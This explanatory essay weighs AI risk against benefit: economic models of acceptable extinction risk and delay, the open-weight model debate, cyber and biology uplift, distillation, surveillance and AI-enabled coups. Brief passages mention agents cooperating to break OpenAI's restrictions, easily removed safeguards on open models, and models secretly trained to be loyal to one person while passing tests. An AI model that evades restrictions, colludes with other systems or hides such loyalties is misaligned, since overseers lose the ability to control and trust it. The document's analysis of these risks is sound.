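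Poorer people have more reason to gamble, because extra consumption is worth more to them. By the same equations, someone with a γ of 2 who consumes half as much as the average American would run the AI for about 11 years and accept an 11 per cent risk. But the calculation assumes that people can switch the AI off and keep what they have gained, and a misaligned superintelligence might not let them.

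### When AI also lengthens lives

In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly danger with a one-time risk. Adopting AI raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year, but everyone may die when it is adopted. With a γ of 2, the largest acceptable risk is 4.9 per cent. Even if AI made everyone infinitely rich overnight, the limit would be only 7.1 per cent, because yearly utility is already 6 and can never rise above 7.

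Longer lives raise the acceptable risk of extinction much more than extra wealth does. If AI also halves the death rate, so that life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9 to 29 per cent. Halving the death rate without any extra growth would justify a risk of about 26 per cent on the same assumptions. Jones notes that longer life and extinction are "in the same units", whereas each extra dollar matters less than the last. Andreessen's argument from lives saved is therefore a much better reason to take risks than his argument from growth.

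Jones also finds that giving the future more weight can push the acceptable risk above 90 per cent. This result depends on his assumption that the birth rate stays constant while the death rate falls. The population then grows faster for ever, and a planner who hardly discounts the future places enormous value on the extra people. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent.

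The first model also leaves out the economic growth that would happen without AI. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, includes this growth and finds the case for taking the risk weaker, because a society that declines AI still gets richer. Houlden's corrected calculations show that pausing first is best in some cases. Jones agrees that waiting may be worthwhile as long as people can still make AI safer.

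Making AI safer takes money as well as time. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) begins with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year each, or about 5 per cent of GDP.

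That is the value of removing the whole risk, and nobody knows how much of the risk money can remove. But in most of the cases he considers, Jones finds that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight. For the United States, this is about $300 billion a year, roughly what Nielsen says the country spent on fire safety in 2014. A techno-optimist could support such spending without wanting any delay.

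### Whether faster growth is safer

Jones assumes that a society is safe if it forgoes AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, drop that assumption and make the strongest formal case for speed. Nuclear weapons already exist, so halting technological progress is dangerous too. Even a small yearly risk would eventually bring a catastrophe if it never fell.

Suppose a dangerous stage of technology would take 100 years to pass through, with a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. The total risk is just under 10 per cent. If people develop everything twice as fast, they spend only 50 years in danger and the total risk falls to just under 5 per cent. *AI acceleration*, an article in the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, compares this to travelling quickly through a dangerous area instead of lingering there.

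Hurrying helps only if there is somewhere safer to arrive. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that wealth can make the future safer. In their model, A is the level of technology and also the most that people could consume. They actually consume a share of it, x, and give up the rest for safety, for instance by banning risky methods or paying for pandemic detection. The yearly chance of catastrophe is

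k × A^α × x^β

where k sets the overall level of danger, α (alpha) is how steeply danger rises with technology, and β (beta) is how steeply it falls when people give up consumption. At first people are poor and consume everything, so danger grows with technology. Later they have enough that they would rather buy safety, and danger falls. The authors call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution.

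Humanity has any chance of surviving indefinitely only if β exceeds α, which means that a society putting all its new wealth into safety could make itself safer, and γ exceeds 1, which means that people's appetite for more consumption fades quickly enough. Risk aversion therefore makes Jones's society reluctant to gamble on AI, but it gives Trammell and Aschenbrenner's society a reason to get rich sooner, because rich people will pay for protection.

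In their worked example, with a γ of 1.5 and a present danger of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of long-run survival. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that by about 0.7 percentage points. If AI produced the jump, humanity would be worse off if building that AI carried more than about a 1.1 per cent chance of catastrophe. Many AI researchers put the chance at 10 per cent or higher. If the present danger were 0.5 per cent a year, the jump would be worth more, but it would still justify a risk of only about 5 per cent.

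### Why AI may not fit the model

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result applies when every technology accelerates at once. They point out that if only the dangerous technologies speed up while protection improves at its own pace, acceleration can turn a survivable future into a certain catastrophe. AI could be such a case if models improve in months while laws and protective equipment take years. But AI could also speed up safety research, which would bring it closer to the balanced growth in the model.

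The effect of speed on risk also depends on the source of the danger. *State risk* comes from living with an existing technology, such as a stockpile of missiles, while *transition risk* comes from introducing a new one, such as an AI system whose aims nobody has checked. Trammell and Aschenbrenner extend their formula by multiplying the yearly danger by the pace of development raised to a power ζ (zeta). If people keep the same safety policy and move twice as fast, they spend half as long on each new step, so the risk of each step is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). The risk halves when ζ is 0, stays the same when it is 1, and doubles when it is 2.

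Moving faster improves the odds of survival when it shortens the time spent in danger, but not when the speed itself creates the danger. Training a new superintelligence looks more like the second case, especially if companies in a hurry do less testing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that good policy makes acceleration safe in a wider range of cases, because a richer society takes more precautions. But good policy requires somebody who can see the danger and restrain everyone. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of an earlier version of the model, one commenter supports Carl Shulman's objection that countries may build dangerous weapons for fear of falling behind, however rich they are. The objection applies quite well to the race between AI companies.

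Timing is also a problem. In the worked example, danger keeps rising for about another 25 years before wealth brings it down, but AI companies expect to build superintelligence much sooner.

In the December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the more careful claim that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". This is a good argument against stopping technology altogether. But it also implies that some rates of growth are too fast, and people who want to slow only superintelligence can accept the claim.

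*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the distinction between the two kinds of risk to a scenario from the AI Futures Project. In that scenario, developers working at full speed take 18 months to go from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outdoes top experts at nearly everything, with a 75 per cent chance that people permanently lose control. Slowing down alone would not help, because people would live with dangerous systems for longer and developers would still take every risky step. Delay helps only if safety research makes the later systems less dangerous, and nobody has measured how productive that research is.

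Gan proposes that a developer first put all its computing power into safety research, then follow its original path up to a year late. In the scenario, computing power quadruples in a year, so the late developer could match its original research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the difference for more safety work. If safety research is just productive enough for the plan to stay within Gan's limits on monthly risk and delay, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent. This figure is not a forecast, because the inputs are judgements, but it suggests that a year spent on safety could achieve far more than a year of doing everything more slowly.

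### Counting people who do not exist yet

How much delay is acceptable also depends on whose lives count. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considers everyone who could live if civilisation spread to other stars. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has around ten trillion stars, and he assumes each could support ten billion people. On these figures, every second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

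Bostrom concludes that safety should come before speed, though this sounds like an argument for going as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a tiny part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future would last a billion years, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth ten million years. A century's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by one part in ten million. Anyone who shares Verdon's hope of filling the galaxy with conscious life therefore has a very strong reason to put safety first.

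The ten-million-year figure holds only if waiting is safe. If other dangers carry a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year and AI could remove them, a ten-year delay would add about one percentage point of risk, cancelling the reduction it was meant to achieve. Bostrom's argument still favours safety over speed, but it doesn't justify waiting indefinitely.

The longtermist argument also requires more sacrifice than most living people would accept. Shulman and Thornley point out in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that it implies humanity should reduce existential risk even if the present generation must make extreme sacrifices, so democratic governments can't base policy on it. They prefer ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they say already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

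### Counting only people alive now

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) leaves out future generations and considers only what would be best for people already alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery that might kill a patient who will certainly die before long without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure ageing. He had already written in 2003 that people who count only existing lives should care more about speed.

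His simplest calculation compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years. In that case, building it raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent (1 − 40/1,400). If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

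Few people would take a 97 per cent chance of death for a 3 per cent chance of living 1,400 years, and Bostrom does not claim that they should. His later models allow for waiting while AI becomes safer. The table shows how long it would be best to wait, depending on the risk today and how quickly safety research reduces it.

| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
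|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of what remains | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% of what remains | No wait | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% of what remains | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% of what remains | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting is worthwhile roughly as long as each year of delay lowers the risk from AI by more than people's risk of dying of something else that year. The longest waits make sense when safety research works at a moderate pace, because there is little point in waiting if it hardly works and no need to wait long if it works very quickly.

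These figures overstate the cost of a short delay. To match an average of 40 years left, Bostrom gives everyone a constant one-in-40 chance of dying each year. Fewer than one person in 100 actually dies in a given year, because most people's deaths are decades away. Using the real death rate in his model lengthens the best delay from eight months to roughly ten years, for example, when the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year.

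Other assumptions can lengthen or shorten the best delay. If the risk is 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the best choice in Bostrom's table is to build superintelligence immediately. If people also value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, they should wait 29 years, because centuries of extra life no longer count for so much. If life after superintelligence would be twice as good as well, the best choice is again to build it immediately.

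Bostrom favours moving quickly until developers can build superintelligence, then pausing before they use it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers could learn more from studying the finished system than from guessing about it in advance. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a little over a year. But the pause would come when competitors had the most to gain by ignoring it. Developers would also have to contain the system while they studied it, which OpenAI failed to do with much weaker agents.

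The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The charge is only partly fair, since waiting for years is often the best option in Bostrom's tables. Bostrom also says that his models do not by themselves support any policy. He warns that a pause could come too early and discredit later ones, or let chips and algorithms accumulate so that AI advances dangerously fast once the pause ends.

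### How much safety a year's delay has to buy

If only living people count, a one-year delay to superintelligence has to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points to save as many lives as it loses. This assumes that superintelligence would end all deaths immediately if it did not kill everyone. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, so a year's delay would lose 60 million lives. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would save 82 million lives on average, and 60 million ÷ 82 million is about 0.7.

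The most generous assumption about AI's benefits is that it would end all deaths at once. Less generous assumptions lower the figure, and so does counting future people.

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI ends all deaths at once | 0.7 percentage points |
| AI prevents half of all deaths | 0.4 |
| AI prevents half of all deaths, and each person saved gains 20 years, while extinction costs people 40 years each | 0.2 |
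| AI prevents a tenth of all deaths | 0.07 |
| AI ends all deaths, but the 13 billion or so people likely to be born in the next century count equally | 0.3 |
| Everyone who could ever live counts equally, as in *Astronomical Waste* | 0.0000001 |

A slow roll-out of new treatments lowers the figure less than one might expect. If AI took ten years to end all deaths, a year's delay would push the whole schedule back by a year, and about 60 million more people would still die, though many of them later. The figure depends more on how many deaths AI would eventually prevent that doctors and narrower AI systems could not. It would be higher if, for example, superintelligence also removed a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of extinction from other causes. A year's delay would then have to reduce AI risk by about 0.1 percentage points more.

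People of different ages would also set different thresholds. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has less than a one-in-1,000 chance of dying this year, so a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would be in their interest. Someone in their late eighties has about a one-in-ten chance of dying this year and might reasonably want AI much sooner. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have the most to gain from speed, although grandparents may prefer to wait for their grandchildren's sake.

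Whether a year's delay could reduce the risk by 0.7 percentage points depends on how large the initial risk is. If it is 25 per cent, as Amodei has suggested, safety work would have to remove only about a thirty-fourth of it. The share rises to about a fourteenth if the risk is 10 per cent, and to nearly three-quarters if it is 1 per cent, which is a lot to expect from a year. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model that starts from a 75 per cent risk, assumes that a year of safety research removes almost two-thirds of the later danger. Nobody has shown that a year of research can do that, but if the initial risk is 10 per cent or more, it would need to do far less to justify the delay. The delay might not reduce the risk at all if rival developers carried on as before.

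## Whether spreading AI widely makes it safer

A company that delays its best model to make it safer achieves less if anyone can download a rival's model that is nearly as good. Many techno-optimists still want developers to keep releasing these downloadable "open-weight" models, which are the main way to put AI in as many hands as possible. They think wide access is safest because most people will use AI to protect themselves and nobody will be able to monopolise it.

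Few people object to open models that can't do serious harm. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis even without a signal. A broadcaster in New Zealand is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The dispute is about the most capable open models, which are only months behind the best closed ones.

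### Access, development and control

"Decentralised AI" can mean that many people have access to AI, that many organisations develop it, or that no small group controls what it does and who may use it. These don't always go together. A chatbot may have hundreds of millions of users while a single company decides how it behaves.

| Arrangement | Who has access | Who develops the next model | Who controls the system |
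|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model sold online | Anyone the company accepts as a customer | The company | The company |
| Open-weight model | Anyone with the hardware | Mostly the original developer | Everyone who has a copy |
| Shared public laboratory | Researchers whom it admits, and perhaps the public | Many institutions together | Whoever governs the laboratory |

Open weights give more people access to AI and some control over it, but they do much less to spread its development. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. People can alter such a model but can't rebuild it, and they depend on the developer for a better one.

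An argument for one kind of decentralisation may therefore not support another. Andreessen claims that AI's owners will sell it to all eight billion people, but having access to AI wouldn't necessarily give the buyers any control. Buterin fears a five-person board running a country, and cheap chatbots for everyone would not take control away from such a board.

### The July 2026 letter

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the latest dispute to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Some American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. On 24 July technology companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). NVIDIA's copy lists 25 original signatories, including Microsoft,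 Meta, Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation and Andreessen's firm. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX.

The signatories argue that open weights give small organisations cheap access to advanced AI, keep the market competitive and mean customers don't have to depend on one supplier. They accept that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they think defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models, and that relying on a few closed models would create "a small number of single points of failure".

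They also compare open weights to open-source software, which outsiders can inspect and repair. The comparison is only partly right. A programmer can read source code and fix a faulty line, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read that way. Someone who finds a dangerous behaviour also can't correct the copies others have already downloaded.

Having the weights does help researchers, though. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the government, says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that some of its safety research requires them. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #179 Part 2* that developers could instead let researchers examine the weights without publishing them. That would help only the researchers a developer chose to admit, which may exclude its critics.

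The signatories make a stronger case when they say customers need protection from their suppliers. A company can change or withdraw a closed model at any time, and a government can force it to. In 2026, American export controls temporarily shut down Anthropic's model Fable 5. A hospital that relied on it would have lost access through no fault of its own, but nobody can take back an open model that a hospital runs on its own computers.

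Another argument for variety is that rival AI systems could check one another, and might expose one that had dangerous aims. This works only if the systems differ. A million copies of one open model share the same faults, and the agents that broke OpenAI's restrictions in the summer did so by cooperating.

Many of the signatories would profit from open weights. Nvidia, for instance, sells chips to whoever runs the models. Mowshowitz accuses the signatories of wanting other companies' products to become commodities while keeping their own closed. Anthropic earns its money from closed models, so suspicion about motives applies to both sides.

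### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July it published a reply by Amodei, who wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not make anyone safer, because those who want to launch attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

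His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military domination or repression. That fear applies whether or not the weights are open, and the most dangerous model might be one a government trains in secret. He also worries about misuse and misalignment, and thinks open weights can make both worse. He asks for stricter controls on chips, action against large-scale copying of American models, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

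The same tests would still be harder for open models to pass. If testers find that a closed model can help someone make a biological weapon, the company can add filters, monitor its customers and ban the dangerous ones. The developer of an open model can't rely on these measures because users run their own copies. Some open models would therefore fail where equally capable closed ones passed. The tests would ban particular models because they are dangerous, not because they are open, but the practical effect on developers whose models failed might be the same.

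Amodei accepts that the tests would have to be global to work, so even the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks it might, at least to prevent biological attacks. Without China, American rules would do little to limit what attackers can download, since the best open models are Chinese. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that penalising open models in the US would hand leadership in them to other countries.

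### Concentration as a risk in itself

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, takes catastrophic risk seriously but thinks that many people worried about it have accepted centralisation too easily. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he criticises "a permissioned frontier", where a few private companies decide who may work on the most advanced AI and what research they may pursue. His example is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers for users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected, but Konwinski's main complaint is that the company assumed it had the right to make that decision.

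His main remedy is to decentralise AI development. He wants a research commons in which universities, companies and governments share computing power and advanced models, so that scientists don't have to join a secretive company to study the best AI. He compares this to the internet, whose designers kept its basic protocols open for anyone to build on. Medicine and aviation became safer because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes, and he thinks AI safety needs the same scrutiny.

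Konwinski rejects "openness at all costs", and a commons would not have to publish the weights of a dangerous model. It could therefore provide many of the independent critics that the letter's signatories want without giving every criminal a copy. But somebody would have to decide who gets access. Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded commons could not match the budgets of the largest companies, so those companies might keep most of their power.

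A new company at the frontier could also intensify the race, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Open releases may speed it up too. Mowshowitz quotes a report that Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, had met several labs to discuss how American open models could catch up with Chinese ones. But open models could also slow the race, because a company has less reason to spend billions on a lead if rivals will give away something nearly as good a few months later. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

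### What nobody can take back

Mowshowitz argues that open models at the frontier are unsafe and that "nothing can fix this", since users can remove the safeguards and developers can't withdraw a model after releasing it. Once a model is capable enough for one malicious user to cause a catastrophe, releasing it gives everyone the power to do so, including people who will use that power.

Mowshowitz then argues against open weights on grounds of freedom. He argues that governments will not let private individuals threaten whole nations, so if dangerous models are on everyone's computers, governments will start watching everyone's computers. He thinks keeping such a model closed would leave people much freer than releasing it and policing its users. This argument should trouble accelerationists, who oppose restrictions on AI partly because they fear that kind of surveillance.

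The argument depends on how capable a model has to be before one user could do that much damage. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the threshold has proved higher than he expected, and accepts that supporting open weights below it is a consistent position. Governments can also respond without monitoring people's computers, for instance by requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to check their orders. Mowshowitz doubts, though, that defences against a few foreseeable attacks will be enough once AI is sufficiently advanced.

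Tests of recent models support what he says about safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. A developer could release a more cautious open model, but someone else could then remove its safeguards.

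### How long defenders have

The gap between open and closed models gives defenders time to prepare. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on a collection of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. An American ban on releasing open weights would therefore not have delayed attackers' access to the best open model.

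How far open models lag depends on what researchers measure. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months in general ability between January and May 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis on LessWrong, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions, but only 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, so open models may be further behind than their published scores suggest.

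In July 2026, AISI's researchers estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind in computer security, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's estimate from October.

| What the researchers compared | Gap behind closed models |
|---|---|
| General ability, best open model, December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
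| General ability, best American open model, December 2026 (Raschka) | 177 days |
| General ability, average from January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Computer security, July 2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Computer security, October 2026 (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |

These comparisons leave out companies' unreleased models. Defenders gain from a stronger private model only if its developer lets them use it.

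In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, to selected defenders instead of the public. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, report that the defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. GLM-5.3, an open model with similar abilities, came out about five months after the defenders got Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's researchers found its safeguards easy to get round. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but SaferAI had found the same weakness in the previous version.

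Five months is enough to find many flaws but often not enough to repair them, as the backlog in Anthropic's own ledger shows. If a hospital takes nine months to install a repair and open models catch up in six, its computers are exposed for three months. With no head start, they would be exposed for all nine. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that there is little point in debating access to closed models when open ones are so close behind. He is right that restrictions can't keep these abilities from attackers for long, but even a short gap has value because it reduces the time that computers are exposed.

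Developers of open models can lengthen the gap by delaying release. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed publishing the model's weights while it worked on safety. Since users can remove the safeguards, such a delay helps mainly by giving defenders more time. A rule requiring developers to wait until maintainers have repaired the worst flaws before releasing open models would preserve most of the benefits of openness, though somebody would have to enforce it in every country with a capable developer.

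The wave of serious software flaws in October made at least one supporter of open weights reconsider. Nathan Lambert, whose newsletter Interconnects AI had signed the July letter, wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that the dangers of AI in computer security had begun to materialise, though he took the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. The episode is weak evidence against open weights, because researchers had used closed models to find the flaws in PHP. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a more direct test, in which GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update.

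Months of warning help much less against a pandemic. Amodei argues that a capable model might let someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

### What AI added for beginners in a laboratory

The danger from biology depends on how much AI helps people without laboratory skills. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks, they attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the companies' safety filters.

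AI made no clear difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). People with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks and usually got further before failing. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most.

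These results are reassuring about the models of mid-2025. They show that a model can do well in written biology tests without making its users competent in the lab, where they have to notice when cells look unhealthy or the model has given them the wrong sequence. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it.

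We can learn much less from the trial about the models of late 2026. If open models are at most ten months behind, they had overtaken the models in the trial by mid-2026, so the results are out of date even for models that people can download for free. Newer systems make fewer mistakes, and people have had more practice using them. The trial also left out some obstacles that a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Somebody would have to repeat the trial with current models, and with people who already have some training, to learn how much the danger has grown.

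### Learning from a rival's model

Open models may be so close behind partly because of distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a second model to produce similar answers. This costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch. The second model may lack the first one's safeguards, since its developer can choose which answers to copy, and distillation doesn't copy filters that run outside the first model.

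The signatories of the July letter defend distillation as a common way to improve models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, calls this the letter's one surprising note. The signatories distinguish distillation from "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", which they want governments to deal with through targeted laws. Amodei also wants targeted measures, but he is more worried about distillation. He argues that it lets Chinese companies get round export controls by building better models than their chip supply would otherwise allow. He thinks it can bring them within a few months of the American frontier but not put them ahead.

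Anthropic's reply to the letter describes Chinese distillation as an industrial-scale operation backed by an authoritarian state that wants to overtake the United States. Jensen Huang of Nvidia sees nothing unusual in the practice. In an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, he compares distillation to the way people constantly learn from one another and says that a smarter AI can also be a safer one.

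Huang's comparison may justify the technique, but it doesn't address the complaint that copying on this scale gets around export controls. If distillation explains much of the progress of Chinese models, keeping weights secret offers less protection than it seems, because customers who buy a model's answers can use them to help copy it.

Preventing distillation would lengthen the gap and give defenders more time. But to do this, companies have to monitor how customers use their models and decide which customers are competitors. The Anthropic policy that Konwinski criticised was aimed at distillation, so an effective crackdown would give the leading companies more of the power he wants to take from them.

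### How small risks add up

A very small chance of misuse by each user can become a large chance overall. Let p be the chance that a given user causes a catastrophe in a given year, and n the number of users. If users act independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p is one in a billion, since hardly anyone would try and most who tried would fail. The table shows the yearly risk for different numbers of users, and how many otherwise successful attacks new defences would have to stop to keep that risk at 0.1 per cent.

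| Number of users | Yearly chance of a catastrophe | Share of attacks that new defences must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | None |
| 1 million | 0.1% | None |
| 10 million | 1% | 90% |
| 100 million | 9.5% | 99% |
| 1 billion | 63% | 99.9% |

If the number of users grows tenfold, defences must let through only a tenth as large a share of attacks to keep the number of successful attacks from rising. The same is true if the number of users stays constant but a better model makes each of them ten times as likely to succeed. Several imperfect defences can achieve this together. If checks on DNA orders, clean indoor air and fast vaccines each stopped 90 per cent of the attacks that got past the others, only one attack in 1,000 would succeed. Filters and account bans on a closed model can provide another layer. If they would stop 90 per cent of attacks, releasing the model's weights means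 the other defences must let through only a tenth as large a share to compensate.

Nobody knows the value of p, and it varies enormously between people. A thousand vetted security researchers are far less dangerous than a thousand strangers. Someone planning an attack will go to some trouble to get a capable model, so the first million users of an open model may include most of the dangerous ones, and the next hundred million may add little risk. Extra users can also strengthen defences, as the letter's signatories say. They help more in computer security, where one person's fix can protect everyone, than in biology.

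Restricting access to AI may not reduce the danger, because each remaining user may have far more power over everyone else. If only five organisations had the most powerful AI, and each had a 2 per cent chance a year of using it to seize control, the yearly risk of a catastrophe would be about 9.6 per cent, almost the same as the risk from 100 million users in the table.

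## Whether preventing catastrophe would concentrate too much power

Any rule that keeps dangerous AI from some people gives others the job of enforcing it. If the enforcers must watch everyone or keep the best AI for themselves, they may gain power that nobody can check. An unrestrained race to build AI could also produce a tyranny, because whoever pulled ahead could use AI to rule. The objection that safety measures concentrate power is therefore strongest against measures that would concentrate it more than such a race would.

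### Surveillance and world government

Critics who expect safety measures to lead to tyranny often cite Bostrom's 2019 paper on the vulnerable world. Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Ordinary policing would then fail, since it mostly catches people after the crime. He thinks such a society would need preventive policing that stops nearly every attempt. He illustrates this with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyzes the recordings in real time and sends anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. Since policing cannot stop governments from attacking one another, he also considers global governance strong enough to make states cooperate.

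Bostrom does not recommend building any of this now, and he accepts that such powers could entrench a tyranny. Officers could listen to every judge, journalist and opposition politician. Even if the software wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000 each day, they would also have to investigate about 80,000 innocent people daily.

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, fears that efforts to prevent catastrophe could lead to a totalitarian world state. In a 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, he said that lists of existential risks should include such a state. He thinks the political solution people usually propose for nuclear weapons or runaway technology is a world government powerful enough to control them. In his Christian version of the argument, the Antichrist takes over by talking constantly about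 Armageddon and promising peace and safety. Douthat objected that such a ruler would want the surveillance and military technology that Thiel invests in.

Thiel is right that a world tyranny would be unusually hard to end. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that contact with freer and richer neighbours weakens totalitarian governments, and a government that ruled everyone would have no neighbours. But Thiel's argument is an objection to world government as a remedy, and it doesn't affect how large the danger is. Governments have also controlled some terrible weapons without a world state. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, international inspectors visit chemical plants and military sites. By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that member states had declared.

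The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, but it has failed too. Syria joined in 2013, gave up the weapons it had declared, and used sarin again in 2017. The 1972 ban on biological weapons, which has no inspectors, did much worse. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest germ-warfare programme in history. Inspection seems to achieve a good deal without world government. But if a weapon could kill everyone, one violation on Syria's scale would be too many, and Bostrom's harsher measures would become tempting.

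### Rulers who need nobody's help

In August 1991 hardliners in the Soviet government sent tanks into Moscow to seize power. The KGB's elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle, because a leader with enough capable machines would not need soldiers, officials or engineers who might refuse. They think heads of state, military officers and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to attempt such a coup, and that established democracies are also at risk.

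They describe three ways it could happen. A head of state could insist that military and government AI systems obey one person. A developer could train a model to be secretly loyal to someone, so that it behaved normally in tests and served that person later. Since models now help to build their successors, the loyalty might pass to later models. Or a company's leaders could keep its best model to themselves and use huge numbers of copies as strategists, hackers and weapons designers, while the rest of the world had nothing comparable.

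Davidson and his colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, whoever gives the order. They want independent auditors to search models for secret loyalties, and they want several institutions to share access to the most dangerous abilities. They also want armies to buy autonomous weapons from more than one supplier, so that no single group controls them all.

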